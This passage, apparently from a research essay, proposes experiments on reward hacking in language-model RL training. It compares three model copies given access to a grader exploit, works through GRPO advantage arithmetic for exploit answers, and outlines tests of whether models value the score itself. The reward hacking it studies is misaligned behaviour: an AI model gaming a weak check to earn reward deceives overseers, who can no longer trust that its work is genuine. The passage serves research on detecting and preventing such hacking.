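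*SimHack* (2026) describes a set-up that researchers could adapt. A model solves programming exercises and receives a reward of 0.5 for code that runs, plus 3 if the code either passes a full set of tests or satisfies a weaker check that the model can influence. Honest work and the exploit can therefore earn the same reward, but the full tests reveal which one the model used. An independent check like this is essential. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising rewards can hide a growing share of exploits and that training records alone can't expose them. Two notions of a correct answer produce the same training record if both are consistent with the grader's verdicts.

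Researchers could train three copies of one model. The first would learn the exercises with the weaker check sealed off, and would gain access to the exploit only after solving 99% of them. The second could use the exploit from the start. The third would first spend the same number of steps on an unrelated skill, such as translation, and then learn the exercises with the exploit available. This third copy corresponds to the control animals that first learned about a different cue, and would show whether long training alone makes a model slower to learn anything new.

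After the exploit became available, the first copy should work only on exercises it had already mastered. On harder problems, the exploit would earn more reward than honest work, and increasing the reward is the surest way to undo blocking. All three copies would also need the same small number of exploits inserted among their answers, because a model can't learn from an exploit it never tries, whatever it values.

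Under GRPO, the effect of these inserted answers should depend on how much reward the other answers in the group earn. If seven honest answers and one exploit all earn 3.5, every advantage is zero, and the first copy learns nothing from the exploit. If the second copy is still a beginner and its seven honest answers all run but fail the tests, those answers each earn 0.5 while the exploit earns 3.5. The exploit's advantage is then 2.65, so the update strongly reinforces it.

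A difference in how often the copies cheat would show only that the head start protected a behaviour. The researchers could test for goals by changing each copy's beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and seeing which copy's behaviour changed to match. They could also offer a choice between a solved exercise with no score and a score with no solved exercise, first when the score affects later training and then when the model has good reason to believe that it affects nothing. A copy that wanted the score only as a means should stop choosing it in the second case. To test the effect of knowing about reward in advance, they could repeat these tests with a small model whose pretraining text contained no discussion of graders or reinforcement learning.

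Finally, the grader could start failing one correct answer in a hundred, in a pattern that can be avoided only by using the exploit. If a head start gives lasting protection, the first copy should keep solving the exercises even though it occasionally loses reward. If a head start only delays the change, as the linear calculation with missed presses suggests, the first copy should gradually come to cheat as often as the second.
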